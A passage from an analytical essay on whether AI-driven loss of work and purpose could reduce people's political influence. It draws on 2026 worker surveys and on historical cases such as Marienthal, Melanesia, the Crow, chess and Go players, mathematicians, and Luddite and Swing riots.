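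The offers also let people choose whether to give up their jobs. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews research on unemployed people, pensioners, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses, and concludes that their wellbeing depends partly on whether they left work voluntarily. It also depends on whether they find the benefits of work elsewhere, and on social norms and safety nets. Someone who would happily give up her job in exchange for her full salary might still be miserable if a machine took it and the state paid her the same amount.

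Jacobs's question about redundancy comes closer to that situation. He asked how people would spend their time if they lost their jobs and received a basic income, and let them choose several activities. Of those who worked mainly for pay, 79 per cent chose leisure or travel, but 46 per cent expected to volunteer or care for someone, as did 57 per cent of intrinsic workers. Few people therefore seem to expect to be completely idle. However, Jacobs combines volunteering with caring for relatives, and these differ in how much influence they give people. Looking after a parent matters a great deal to the parent but doesn't give the carer any more say in how their town is run.

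Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept a lower income to leave their jobs. The income they required fell by 2 to 4 per cent of their salary for each standard deviation by which they rated the threat higher. This is worrying if people need to use their leverage before it disappears, because the most threatened workers asked for the least. It need not reflect hopelessness, since it makes sense to accept less for a job that may soon vanish. But that reasoning applies to everyone, and the fall was steeper among intrinsic workers and those who valued community than among those who worked for pay. Gans's model could explain the difference for intrinsic workers, since they have more meaning to lose when a machine can do the same job. Pessimism could also lead workers both to rate the threat higher and to accept less, and Jacobs does not claim to know which came first.

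### A world in which nobody works

Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, asked just over 2,000 US adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65 per cent opposed a world without work, 20 per cent welcomed one and 15 per cent were unsure. The survey also found that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions and 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively.

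Yet 82 per cent of the American workers in Jacobs's survey would give up their own job for an offer of 120 per cent of their salary or less. The two polls sampled different groups, but the two views are also compatible. Someone who quits today still lives among nurses and electricians who go to work, can probably find another job if she gets bored, and, under the survey's assumptions, has a guaranteed income. In a world without work, she would have no job to return to and would depend on whoever paid the dividend.

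Teslo believes that most people sense this instinctively, and that they reject the utopia because they would lose the leverage that their labour and place in institutions give them. The results fit her view, but they also fit simpler ones. Someone who likes their colleagues, or who thinks idleness is bad for the young, would also oppose a world without work.

Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that Americans favour a jobs guarantee over a universal basic income if jobs disappear. Asked who should own robots and AI systems, more of them chose an equal share for every citizen than any other answer. Even among Donald Trump's voters, support for sharing the gains exceeded support for private ownership. Ownership is also what people would most need to secure while they still have leverage. The public therefore seems to want roughly the right thing, but poll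 results don't put any pressure on the people who own these systems.

### Fear of losing work

Estimates of how many workers expect AI to take their jobs range from one in twenty to more than one in three, largely because pollsters ask different questions. The table includes two surveys of American workers, one by Gallup (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026) and one by Groundwork Collaborative with the polling company Ipsos (*AI at Work*, 2026).

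| Survey | Who answered | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs | Workers in four countries | AI is at least somewhat likely to replace my job within ten years | 37% |
| Saad (Gallup) | US workers | I worry that technology could make my job obsolete | 27% |
| Opinium | British workers | AI will fully or partially replace my job within ten years | 20% |
| Groundwork Collaborative | US workers earning under $50,000 | AI will replace my job altogether | 10% |
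| Groundwork Collaborative | High-wage US workers | AI will replace my job altogether | 5% |

The surveys also differ on who is most at risk. In Jacobs's data, 40 per cent of white-collar workers thought replacement likely, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers. Groundwork Collaborative found that low-paid Americans expected it more often than well-paid ones. Both findings could be right if many of the worried white-collar workers are low-paid clerks.

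Repeated questions are more informative because the wording stays the same. Gallup's figure rose by seven points in a year. *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61 per cent in 2024. No other age group's figure rose as fast. For the first time, a majority of young adults (55 per cent) were also more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. These questions measure worry, but the loss-of-meaning claim depends on whether worried young adults are angry, are studying harder or have given up, which the questions don't measure.

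*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Forsey-Smerek and Shah, 2024) analysed a 2024 survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. More of them expected robots and AI to improve their safety, comfort and pay than to worsen them. By October 2026, an index based on more than 7,300 Americans stood at 42 out of 100, below neutral. People expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs, according to *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two surveys suggest that attitudes have become more negative, but they don't measure the change because they covered different countries and asked different questions.

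In an international survey by the Pew Research Center, 71 per cent of Americans said AI would lead to fewer jobs, the third most pessimistic result of any country, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Jacobs found that British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, while Danish and Indian workers thought the reverse. Danes were also the least afraid that AI would replace them. Denmark makes it easy to dismiss workers but supports them generously afterwards, so Danes may have less to fear from losing a job.

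### Worry and hopelessness

Surveys about AI give plenty of evidence that people expect things to go badly. In Elon University's October survey, 83 per cent of US adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and 62 per cent expected most of the remaining jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. None of the questions described here measures hopelessness itself, and only a few concern whether people think they can change anything.

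In one survey, 52 per cent of Americans agreed that AI's impact on the workforce would leave most workers with little control over their futures. But 40 per cent of workers were extremely or very confident that they would control their own career path, and 50 per cent were as confident that they could adapt their skills for their current job. Many people apparently expect others to be more helpless than themselves. They may be overconfident, or they may know their own circumstances better than they know the average worker's.

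An earlier Elon survey, from May 2026, shows a similar contrast for purpose. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, asked 1,505 US adults to choose between two statements. Sixty-four per cent chose the statement that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose and meaning by replacing them in most tasks, and 36 per cent chose the statement that AI would let people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine tasks. There were only two options, so someone who expected little change still had to choose one.

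The researchers also asked the 1,163 people in the sample who used AI language models how thinking about AI made them feel. Only 5 per cent said they felt useless always or very often, while 7 per cent felt obsolete, 23 per cent empowered and 45 per cent curious. Yet 56 per cent thought AI models were smarter than they were, so most of the people who believed this did not often feel useless. This is evidence against the second link in its simplest form, in which being outdone is enough to take purpose away. It is weaker evidence about the effect of being superfluous, because many users still had jobs and families that needed them. The figures may also miss people who avoid AI because it makes them feel useless.

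Users reported dependence more often than despair. About 39 per cent said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 43 per cent used it for major decisions. Part of the difference arises because the researchers counted feelings of uselessness only if they were frequent. But the answers still resemble Krook's scenario, in which people hand over decisions because the advice is good, more than they resemble a loss of hope. Among users, 52 per cent said AI had increased their motivation to learn new skills, and only 5 per cent said it had reduced it.

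Concern can also be a sign of engagement. In the Blue Rose poll, 58 per cent of Americans said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, which suggests they are not indifferent. But this question doesn't measure hopelessness, which depends on whether people think they can get what they want. The imaginary button gives each respondent a power that no citizen has, and pressing it takes no effort, so someone who has given up on politics could press it as readily as a campaigner.

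Answers about institutions are more discouraging. In Elon's October survey, only 11 per cent of workers were highly confident that government agencies would help if AI significantly affected their jobs, and 58 per cent had little or no confidence. Among all adults, 59 per cent thought the wealth AI creates should be widely shared, but 60 per cent thought workers would have to adapt without expecting outside help. People with these views may work hard at retraining but see no point in campaigning for shared ownership. Their hopelessness about politics would reduce the public's influence, even if they were hopeful about their own careers.

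### Political attitudes among threatened workers

Jacobs also asked respondents how AI would affect their country's political system over the next ten years. Workers who cared mainly about pay were the most pessimistic, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who thought AI was likely to replace them were less pessimistic about its effect on politics than people who felt secure.

This may be because many of them did not see replacement as bad news. Among workers who expected AI to take their job, about half of those with non-financial motives thought it would increase the work available in their industry, compared with 23 per cent of those who worked for pay. A programmer who expects to move from writing code to supervising AI systems might say both that AI will take their current job and that it will create more work in the industry.

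Jacobs therefore repeated the analysis with a different measure, whether people expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry. Those who expected harm were much more pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. The relationship was steeper among workers who valued meaning, community or status than among those who worked for pay, as one would expect if the first group had more to lose than their wages. But someone who dislikes AI is likely to give gloomy answers to both questions, so some of the relationship may reflect a general opinion of the technology.

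A separate set of questions in Britain avoids some of that problem because it didn't mention AI. British workers who expected AI to hurt jobs in their industry were also more likely to agree that the economic and political system is "rigged" to serve the rich and powerful. This belief is one of the better signs of political hopelessness in these surveys, since it implies that ordinary participation achieves little. But it can also make people furious. Workers who already thought the system was rigged may also have expected AI to serve the same interests.

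In the summer of 2026, workers in the four countries who expected AI to replace them were no more likely than others to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party. Jacobs did not examine whether they would vote at all, which is where withdrawal would show up first.

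## Communities and professions that lost their role

Whole villages, peoples and professions have sometimes lost the work or way of life that gave them purpose. These cases matter here only if the loss of purpose did harm that hunger, disease or force alone would not have done.

### Marienthal after the mill closed

Marienthal, the village on which Jahoda based her theory of work and the site of Austria's recent job guarantee, grew up around a flax mill that became a large textile factory. The factory closed in 1929. Two years later, only about one family in five had anyone in regular work, and most of the others lived on relief worth about a quarter of normal wages. Marcus reports in *Austria* that the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested studying the village to find out whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary.

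The Marienthal study began at the end of 1931. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) reports that ten psychologists spent about 120 working days in the village. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) explains that none of them was to appear as a reporter, so each did something useful. They visited homes to ask what people needed, handed out clothes, and ran a medical service and a sewing class. When villagers wouldn't keep household accounts, the researchers made keeping them a condition of attending the popular sewing class. Migrant Knowledge (2020) lists records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people, time sheets from 80 people and meal records from 40 families. It adds that many of the researchers were socialists, who would presumably have preferred to find a revolutionary spirit.

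They found that people with unlimited free time did less with it.

| Activity in Marienthal | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the Workers' Library | 1929–31 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper | 1927–30 | −60% |
| Members of the Social Democratic Party | 1927–31 | −33% |
| Members of the German nationalist athletic club | 1927–31 | −52% |
| Members of the Workers' Cycling Club | 1927–31 | none |
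| Members of the cremation society | 1927–31 | +19% |

Cost doesn't explain the declines. The library had stopped charging for loans and just acquired another village's books. The parties and clubs had cut their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing. The main party newspaper cost unemployed readers less than half as much as a lighter paper with the same politics, yet the lighter paper lost only 27 per cent of its subscribers. The organisations that kept their members were mostly ones that saved them money, such as the cycling club, which helped with insurance, and the cremation society, which helped with funerals. However, most of these figures start in 1927, so some of the political decline may have come before the closure.

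The young people still active in politics were mostly those with jobs. Only seven of the 37 members of the Young Socialist Workers were unemployed, and one of the group's officers gave up politics entirely when he lost his job. Turnout stayed above 90 per cent, but Austrian law required people to vote. Four in five voters still chose the Social Democrats, so people's opinions had hardly changed, but they had stopped acting on them.

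The men also lost track of time. One wrote on his time sheet for the late morning, "in the meantime midday comes around". Watching unseen from a window, the researchers saw that almost two-thirds of the men walking down the main street stopped at least twice, compared with about one woman in six. The women had lost their factory jobs too, but they still had children to dress and meals to cook, so their days kept a routine. This supports Jahoda's view that people need tasks they can't put off. But many of the women said they would go back to the factory at once, and not only for the money, which shows that such tasks weren't enough.

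Jahoda and colleagues sorted households into four types. Unbroken families still made plans and looked for work. Resigned families kept the home and children in order but expected nothing. Families in despair kept order too, but were deeply depressed and thought all effort futile. Apathetic families had stopped trying and neglected the home and children. The researchers estimated that 23 per cent of the village was unbroken, 70 per cent resigned and 7 per cent either in despair or apathetic.

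Income fell in the same order. Unbroken families had 34 schillings a month for each adult man or the equivalent in women and children, resigned families had 30, families in despair 25 and apathetic families 19. The researchers thought that losing about five schillings, the difference between mending a child's shoes and keeping the child at home, would push a family into the next group down.

The income figures make it hard to attribute the apathy to lost purpose. Worry about money can stop people reading even when the books are free, and one woman told the researchers that people there had other problems now. Some activity also resumed while the factory was still shut. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929, when people were afraid of starving, and ten in 1930. The wrestling and football clubs closed but started again a year later. Part of the withdrawal was therefore a temporary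 reaction to shock.

The villagers of Marienthal lost their political rights because Austria's government shut down parliament in March 1933 and banned the Social Democratic Party in February 1934. They could not have prevented this by attending more meetings. Resignation across the country may have helped the dictatorship, but a study of one village can't show that. Jahoda, who opposed the new regime, returned in late 1933 and found the regime forcing unemployed people into a work scheme. She supported the scheme anyway because she believed that only work of some kind could counter the resignation.

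### Depopulation in Melanesia

Colonised peoples lost far more than a role. Foreign powers took their land, banned their customs and brought diseases to which they had little resistance. Their histories are relevant here because some observers believed that despair contributed to their deaths.

The most influential writer on this subject was the British doctor and anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who worked in the Melanesian islands of the south-west Pacific in 1908 and 1914. In *The Psychological Factor*, Rivers (1922) argued that loss of interest in life was probably the most powerful cause of the islands' falling population. He saw new diseases, alcohol and guns as only the immediate causes, which killed so many because people no longer much wanted to live.

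Rivers's main evidence came from Simbo, a small island in the Solomons that he called Eddystone. The British had banned head-hunting there. A raid took a few weeks, but it required new canoes, which took months or years to build. Each stage had its own rites and feasts, for which people grew crops and bred pigs. In his view, the ban removed most of what had made life interesting. He collected family trees covering nearly the whole island and found that the share of marriages without children had risen from 19 per cent to 46 per cent in one generation, and to about 53 per cent in the next. Simbo had no white missionary, little alcohol and no record of a severe epidemic, so he ruled out the usual explanations. He thought couples were preventing births or ending pregnancies, and reported people asking why they should have children who would only work for the white man.

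He also found that people were still numerous on islands where they had kept Europeans out, and that their numbers were rising where they had adopted Christianity enthusiastically, which he thought had given them a new interest. He suggested that officials could have replaced human heads with pigs' heads, and raids with canoe races.

Later researchers have mostly rejected this explanation. *Population Decline in Island Melanesia* (2020) calls Rivers's evidence for it weak and argues that sexually transmitted infections, especially gonorrhoea, made many women infertile. It estimates that the decline probably began before 1850 and sped up in the 1880s and 1890s. Britain did not claim the Solomons until 1893, so the ban on head-hunting can't have started the decline. The recovery also fits the medical explanation, since it happened without a return to head-hunting. Ulijaszek, in *Population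 Change, Social Reproduction and Local Understandings of Fertility in Melanesia*, attributes Simbo's renewed growth in the mid-twentieth century largely to better health care, which reduced deaths. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* (Penman, Gupta and Shanks, 2016) describes the depopulation of the Pacific islands generally as a striking case of mass death from infectious disease.

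Disease can explain Rivers's comparisons between islands too. People who kept Europeans out also kept out some of their infections, and a population that grew after an initial fall may simply have survived the worst epidemics. The medical explanation is also partly inference, since hardly any medical records survive from the period, but unlike Rivers's explanation, it accounts for the timing.

Rivers may have seen despair because he was looking for it. He treated British officers for shell shock during the First World War, and the geographer Tim Bayliss-Smith, quoted in University of Cambridge's *Rivers beyond Regeneration*, thinks he came to see the islanders as victims of something similar. Many of his contemporaries also held fixed ideas about Melanesians. Widmer finds that population researchers of the time explained differences between Melanesians and other people by supposed psychological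 and intellectual traits. A European who already believed that islanders gave up and died easily would have found it natural to blame their state of mind.

The islanders also adapted. Ulijaszek describes research on western New Britain, where the population fell sharply after Europeans settled and people responded by founding new villages and taking up new crops and tools. Even the question that Rivers reported may not show a loss of interest in life, since people who refuse to raise children as labourers for a plantation owner may care a great deal about the future and have judged it correctly.

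### Plenty Coups and the end of Crow warfare

Plenty Coups was the last chief of the Crow, a people of the northern American plains whom the United States confined to a reservation in 1884. Late in life he told his story to a white writer but would not talk about the years after the buffalo were gone. "After this nothing happened," he said. The philosopher Jonathan Lear built his book *Radical Hope* (2006) around that sentence, and in 2026 the magazine The Point applied Lear's interpretation to AI.

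Lear's argument is about concepts more than feelings. A Crow warrior earned honour by "counting coups", through deeds such as striking an armed enemy with a stick or stealing a horse tied up in an enemy camp. On the reservation, tribal warfare and horse-taking were illegal. A young man could still be brave, but no act would count as a coup any longer. The Crow had always known they might lose to the Sioux and had words for that, but none for a world in which winning and losing no longer meant anything. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, said of raising her children on the reservation, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand."

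The Point argues that AI could do the same to the concept of merit. If machines offer to complete or "collaborate on" everything a young person does, people may no longer be able to say which work deserves credit. Complaints about cheating assume a clear line between a person's work and a machine's, and the magazine predicts that this line will fade. It also argues that words such as *expertise* and *deliberation* could lose their meaning if people judge an essay or a decision only by whether it works. It therefore calls for places where people read, write and argue without AI.

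This describes coherence, one part of meaning, better than surveys do. A person might report plenty of purpose and still be unable to explain what her achievements are worth. But the comparison with the Crow has a serious weakness, because the United States moved them by force and outlawed their wars, whereas nobody forbids a student to write her own essay. People who want to keep the idea of merit can make rules to protect it, as examiners and sports officials do.

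Plenty Coups's life is evidence against the claim that people who lose meaning withdraw from politics. He advocated for his people for decades after "nothing happened", and testified before Congress several times. By cooperating with the government where it helped, he spared the Crow worse treatment that other peoples received. Lear thinks he could do this because he had a particular kind of hope, trusting that his people would one day have a good life again although he could not say what it would be like. One chief's life can't show how most Crow behaved, and leaders have more reason than others to stay active. But the Crow clearly lost their power before their old life lost its meaning.

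### Self-government and suicide in British Columbia

Governments in Canada suppressed the languages of many Indigenous communities, outlawed their religious practices and took away parents' right to educate their own children. In 1998, the psychologists Chandler and Lalonde published a study of whether young people fared better where communities had regained some control. They compared almost 200 First Nations communities, or bands, in British Columbia, as they recall in *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada’s First Nations*.

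Between 1987 and 1992, about 108 in every 100,000 First Nations people aged 15 to 24 in British Columbia died by suicide each year, compared with 24 in every 100,000 for the province's young people as a whole. Chandler and Lalonde recorded which of six things each First Nations community had: self-government, an early claim to its traditional land, control of its schools, control of health services, control of police and fire services, and a building for cultural activities. The youth suicide rate was 137.5 per 100,000 in communities with none of the six, while no young person died by suicide during those years in communities with all six.

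They also stressed that 111 of the 196 communities had no youth suicides. Most communities were very small, however, and if the 97 deaths had fallen at random on 196 communities of equal size, about 119 would have had none. The differences linked to the six factors are better evidence. The largest was for self-government, with a rate of 18.2 in communities that had it and 121.0 in those that did not. But only about 2,200 young people lived in self-governing communities, so the lower rate represents about two deaths, compared with about thirteen at the higher rate.

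Chandler and Lalonde found the same pattern in a follow-up covering 1993 to 2000, according to a summary by Ɂehdzo Got’ı̨nę Gots’ę́ Nákedı, a resource board in northern Canada. They added two more factors, local control of child welfare and a band council with mostly women members.

Chandler and Lalonde propose that young people protect their lives when they feel connected to their own past and future, and that a community in charge of its own affairs helps them feel this. On this account, influence produces hope. The loss-of-meaning claim requires the reverse, that despair reduces influence. This could also be true, because negotiating with two governments over land takes years, and a community in despair may not be able to do it. Or a third factor, such as money or good leadership, may have produced both influence and hope. Chandler and Lalonde accept that the link may not be causal. To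 separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow suicide rates in the same communities before and after they gained control.

### Housewives after household appliances

Stevenson describes American housewives as a group that lost much of its work without being poor or conquered. Before washing machines and vacuum cleaners, they washed clothes by hand, beat rugs outdoors and cooked from raw ingredients, often from dawn to dusk. The new machines could have given them much more free time, but at first people mostly came to expect whiter shirts, cleaner floors and more elaborate meals. In 1965 mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers combined did half a century later.

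Much of this work was no longer necessary, and Stevenson thinks this left many women with a "meaning gap". Betty Friedan called it "the problem that has no name" in *The Feminine Mystique* (1963). The loss-of-meaning claim is about people who are comfortable but not needed, and these women fit that description better than anyone in Marienthal. They had a home and an income, usually their husband's, but had reason to doubt that their efforts mattered.

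Many of these women did not withdraw. Friedan urged women to find purpose in education, civic life, creative work and paid jobs, and three years later she helped found the National Organization for Women. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century. If a lack of meaning contributed to these changes, it helped women gain influence.

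The evidence for that condition is thin. Stevenson's account relies on Friedan and other writers, and doesn't measure how purposeful housewives felt before and after they bought a washing machine. Contraception, education and changes in the law also helped women into paid work. A larger reason not to take comfort from this case is that women moved into a role that already existed, and employers wanted them. Stevenson describes a worse outcome for many men whose manual jobs disappeared later in the century, and who often also withdrew from their roles as partners, parents, neighbours and volunteers. AI that could do both housework and office work would leave people in the same position as these men.

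The feminist Germaine Greer said she had not fought to free women from vacuum cleaners only to put them on the board of Hoover. She objected that women would still measure their worth by what they produced. People who do that have the most to lose from a machine that produces more than they do.

### Chess and Go

Chess players have lived with superior machines for decades. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years no grandmaster could expect to beat the best programs. The game has since become more popular. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, after pandemic lockdowns and a hit television series, *The Queen's Gambit*, had brought in many beginners. Not all registered members are active players, but the size of the growth shows that people do not always abandon an activity when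 machines become better at it.

Machines probably helped chess. Free programs can show beginners their mistakes and let spectators who aren't experts see who is winning. Professionals prepare with the same programs, but tournaments ban them during play because the audience has come to see what two people can do. The result of a chess game has no other use, whereas the translator's readers wanted to know how to repair a pump and had no reason to care who had written the instructions.

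Go, a board game with a long professional tradition in East Asia, went through the same change much faster. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. Most experts had expected him to win. He retired in 2019, at 36, and said that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be an entity he could not defeat. In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he could no longer enjoy the game. His statements are a clear first-hand account of losing purpose because a machine outdid him, even though he still had money, fame and an audience. But he had also fallen out with South Korea's professional association, which may have made it easier to leave, and he has since turned to designing board games.

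Most professional Go players stayed in the profession after AlphaGo. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They found that the quality of players' decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were more likely to be good than the new moves of earlier years. A study by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest in the opening and among younger players.

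Neither study measured whether the players were happier, and part of the improvement may come from memorised openings. But the age pattern fits the idea that a machine does the most harm to people who had built their lives around being the best before it arrived. Lee had been a professional for twenty years when he played AlphaGo. Shin Jin-seo, who was fifteen at the time, grew up with the programs and became the world's top-ranked player.

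### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test than chess or Go because a proof is correct whoever finds it, so mathematicians can't simply bar machines from the competition. In the second half of 2026, AI systems proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

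The best-known response came before most of these results. On 11 September, Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The 25 signatories accepted that AI could solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harmed mathematics because mathematicians want to understand problems, and solving them is only a proxy for that.

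This resembles Lederman's conclusion that being first doesn't matter in itself. It would also preserve a role for people, since a machine can't understand something on a person's behalf. But the signatories had already won the highest prize under the old rules. A doctoral student who has spent three years on a problem that a machine solves overnight still needs a job, and may find it harder to say that the solution was never the point.

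Individual accounts suggest that the work is changing more than ending. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, said he guided the company's AI, Claude, until it "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified an AI proof that overturned two standard assumptions in computer science, and they also strengthened its result. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, announced AI solutions to what she calls the two big open problems in her field under a headline with two exclamation marks. None of them sounds defeated, but people who have lost interest seldom publish an account of it, and someone who works for an AI company has other reasons to be enthusiastic.

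Mathematicians have also organised. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, a November article in *Quanta Magazine*, reports that thousands of them signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. By then, about half of new papers disclosed a contribution from AI. The declaration attempts to set a rule like the one in chess while universities, journals and students still depend on mathematicians. People who had concluded that nothing they did mattered would probably not have signed it. It is less clear whether the rule can hold, because AI companies publish their results without needing a journal, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

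### What separates adaptation from collapse

The cases differ in at least four ways that could explain why some groups coped better than others.

| Group | Income after the loss | Control of its own affairs | People who still wanted its work | Speed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal | About a quarter of wages | Some, until the dictatorship | Almost none | Months | Resignation, partly temporary |
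| Simbo | Uncertain | Lost to Britain | Colonial planters | Decades | Population fell, mainly through disease |
| The Crow | Lost their livelihood | Lost to the United States | Few outsiders | Years | Lost meaning, but continued advocacy |
| American housewives | Kept, through husbands | Limited by law and custom | Families, then employers | Decades | Moved into paid work |
| Chess players | Kept by top professionals | Kept | A growing audience | About a decade | The game grew |
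| Go players | Kept by top professionals | Kept | An audience | About a year | Better play, one famous retirement |
| Mathematicians | Kept so far | Kept | Students and colleagues | Months | Protest, new rules and new ways of working |

The speed of the change explains the least about which groups collapsed. Go professionals had about a year to adjust, while chess players had a decade, and both professions carried on. Income explains more, since no group that kept its income collapsed. But those groups also kept an audience or found an employer, so it is impossible to tell from seven cases which of these mattered most. Control of a group's own affairs may work differently from speed and income. Chess federations could ban computers from tournaments because they ran the tournaments. The Crow could not decide what would count as courage on a reservation, because the United States had already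 defined which acts were crimes.

All the groups that adapted lived in societies that still needed people. Housewives could look for jobs because employers had vacancies, and chess fans pay for tournaments out of their wages. There would be no vacancies or wages in the deep redundancy that Bostrom imagines.

These histories give little support to the claim that loss of meaning causes disempowerment. On Simbo and among the Crow, foreign governments took power before people lost their sense of purpose. In Marienthal, people withdrew while they still had the vote and a strong party, as the claim predicts, but they were also hungry, and a dictatorship then took away what they had stopped using. A clear example would be a group that stayed well paid and self-governing, lost its purpose, and then let its own institutions decay. Mathematicians could become the first. They run their journals, prizes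 and hiring committees largely through work they get no extra pay for, such as checking each other's papers. If they begin to refuse that work while their salaries and posts are still secure, that will be a better sign of withdrawal than what they say about their feelings.

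## Whether people without hope revolt or withdraw

Unemployed villagers in Marienthal gave up their newspapers and party meetings, which is consistent with the fourth link in the chain. Some people who lost work to machines have instead rioted or voted for parties that promised to punish someone. These responses have different effects on public order and on people's influence.

| Response | Visible signs | Public order | People's influence |
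|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Falling turnout, union membership and attendance at meetings | Calm | Falls, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Revolt | Riots, sabotage and attacks on individuals | Unstable | May rise through concessions or fall through repression |
| Electoral backlash | Votes for angry or outsider parties | Mostly calm, though governments change | Kept, as long as votes decide who governs |

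Voting is a form of participation, so an electoral backlash is evidence against the claim that people without hope withdraw, even when the voters are bitter. If they usually do withdraw, a government that watches only for unrest will see no sign of a problem.

### Unemployment and voting

In *Economic Adversity and Voter Turnout* (1982), the political scientist Steven Rosenstone considered whether hardship mobilises voters, because they want the government to do something about it, or makes them withdraw, because they are too busy keeping "body and soul together" to think about politics. His American data supported withdrawal. But he attributed it more to distraction than to despair, and a public dividend would remove much of that distraction.

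Later European studies come closer to measuring hopelessness. *Off to a Bad Start* (Emmenegger, Marx and Schraff, 2017) used a long-running German survey and found that unemployment in early adulthood reduced people's interest in politics. *Are the Unemployed Less Politically Involved?* (Marx and Nguyen, 2016) found that unemployed Europeans had less confidence in their ability to take part in politics. A Dutch panel study by Emmenegger and colleagues points towards backlash instead. People with insecure or no work were less inclined to believe that politicians respond to people like them, and those who had lost that belief were more likely to support protest parties.

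Burden and Wichowsky (2014) found in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* that American voter turnout rises with unemployment, contrary to the view that a poor economy depresses turnout. They argued that a worsening economy pushes worried citizens to speak up.

Both findings can be true, because most voters in a recession still have jobs. Suppose unemployment rises from 5 to 10 per cent and losing a job makes a person 10 percentage points less likely to vote. Those job losses alone would lower turnout by half a point. If worry makes everyone else 0.6 points more likely to vote, total turnout rises slightly even though the people who lost their jobs are voting less.

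How unemployed people themselves respond also seems to depend on how many others are out of work. Washington Monthly's *Does unemployment make people more likely to vote* (2012) describes a comparison between Americans who lost their jobs in the four weeks before an election and those who lost them in the four weeks after. The two groups should be much alike, except that only the first was jobless on election day. Job loss made people less likely to vote in states with low unemployment and more likely to vote in states with high unemployment.

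Aytaç, Rau and Stokes (2020), in *Beyond opportunity costs*, found a similar pattern, although in their data being unemployed always lowered turnout, and a high unemployment rate only weakened the effect. They argue that when unemployment is high, opposition candidates blame the government, which makes unemployed people angry, and anger moves people to act. When unemployment is low, they argue, campaigns ignore the subject, and unemployed people tend to blame themselves and become depressed.

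On this account, the people AI has affected so far are in the position where withdrawal is most likely. American unemployment is still low, and most of the young people affected were never hired, so they have no layoff to protest. If AI later put a third of the workforce out of work, unemployment would dominate election campaigns, and the same people might become angry voters.

Charles and Stephens (2011), in *Employment, Wages and Voter Turnout*, found that when employment and wages rose in an American county, turnout fell in elections for governor but did not change in elections for president, possibly because people who work more have less time to follow state politics. The unemployed Finns who received a basic income also voted slightly more, so a lack of work does not by itself make people politically passive.

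### Machine-breaking

The best-known revolt against machines began in the English Midlands in 1811, when skilled textile workers who called themselves Luddites destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in three months. They had no legal way to protect their trade. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York.

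The Captain Swing riots, a later and larger wave, provide better evidence on cause and effect. They began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, attacks on officials and the breaking of threshing machines. Threshing, or beating grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had the machines. The probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a known machine and 13.6 per cent in the others.

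Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where machines would spread. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers seldom grew on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but soil type had made no clear difference to unrest in earlier decades.

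By this method, each recorded machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 additional riots, which is surprisingly high given that the average parish had 0.3. The most likely reason is that the records miss most machines. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertisements that mentioned one. If each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, the effect per machine is closer to 0.7 riots, which is still substantial.

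Labourers rioted less where they could find other work. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families kept a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons, which Caprettini and Voth regard as suggestive, imply that AI would cause more unrest if it took over most kinds of work at once, because people would have no other trade to move into.

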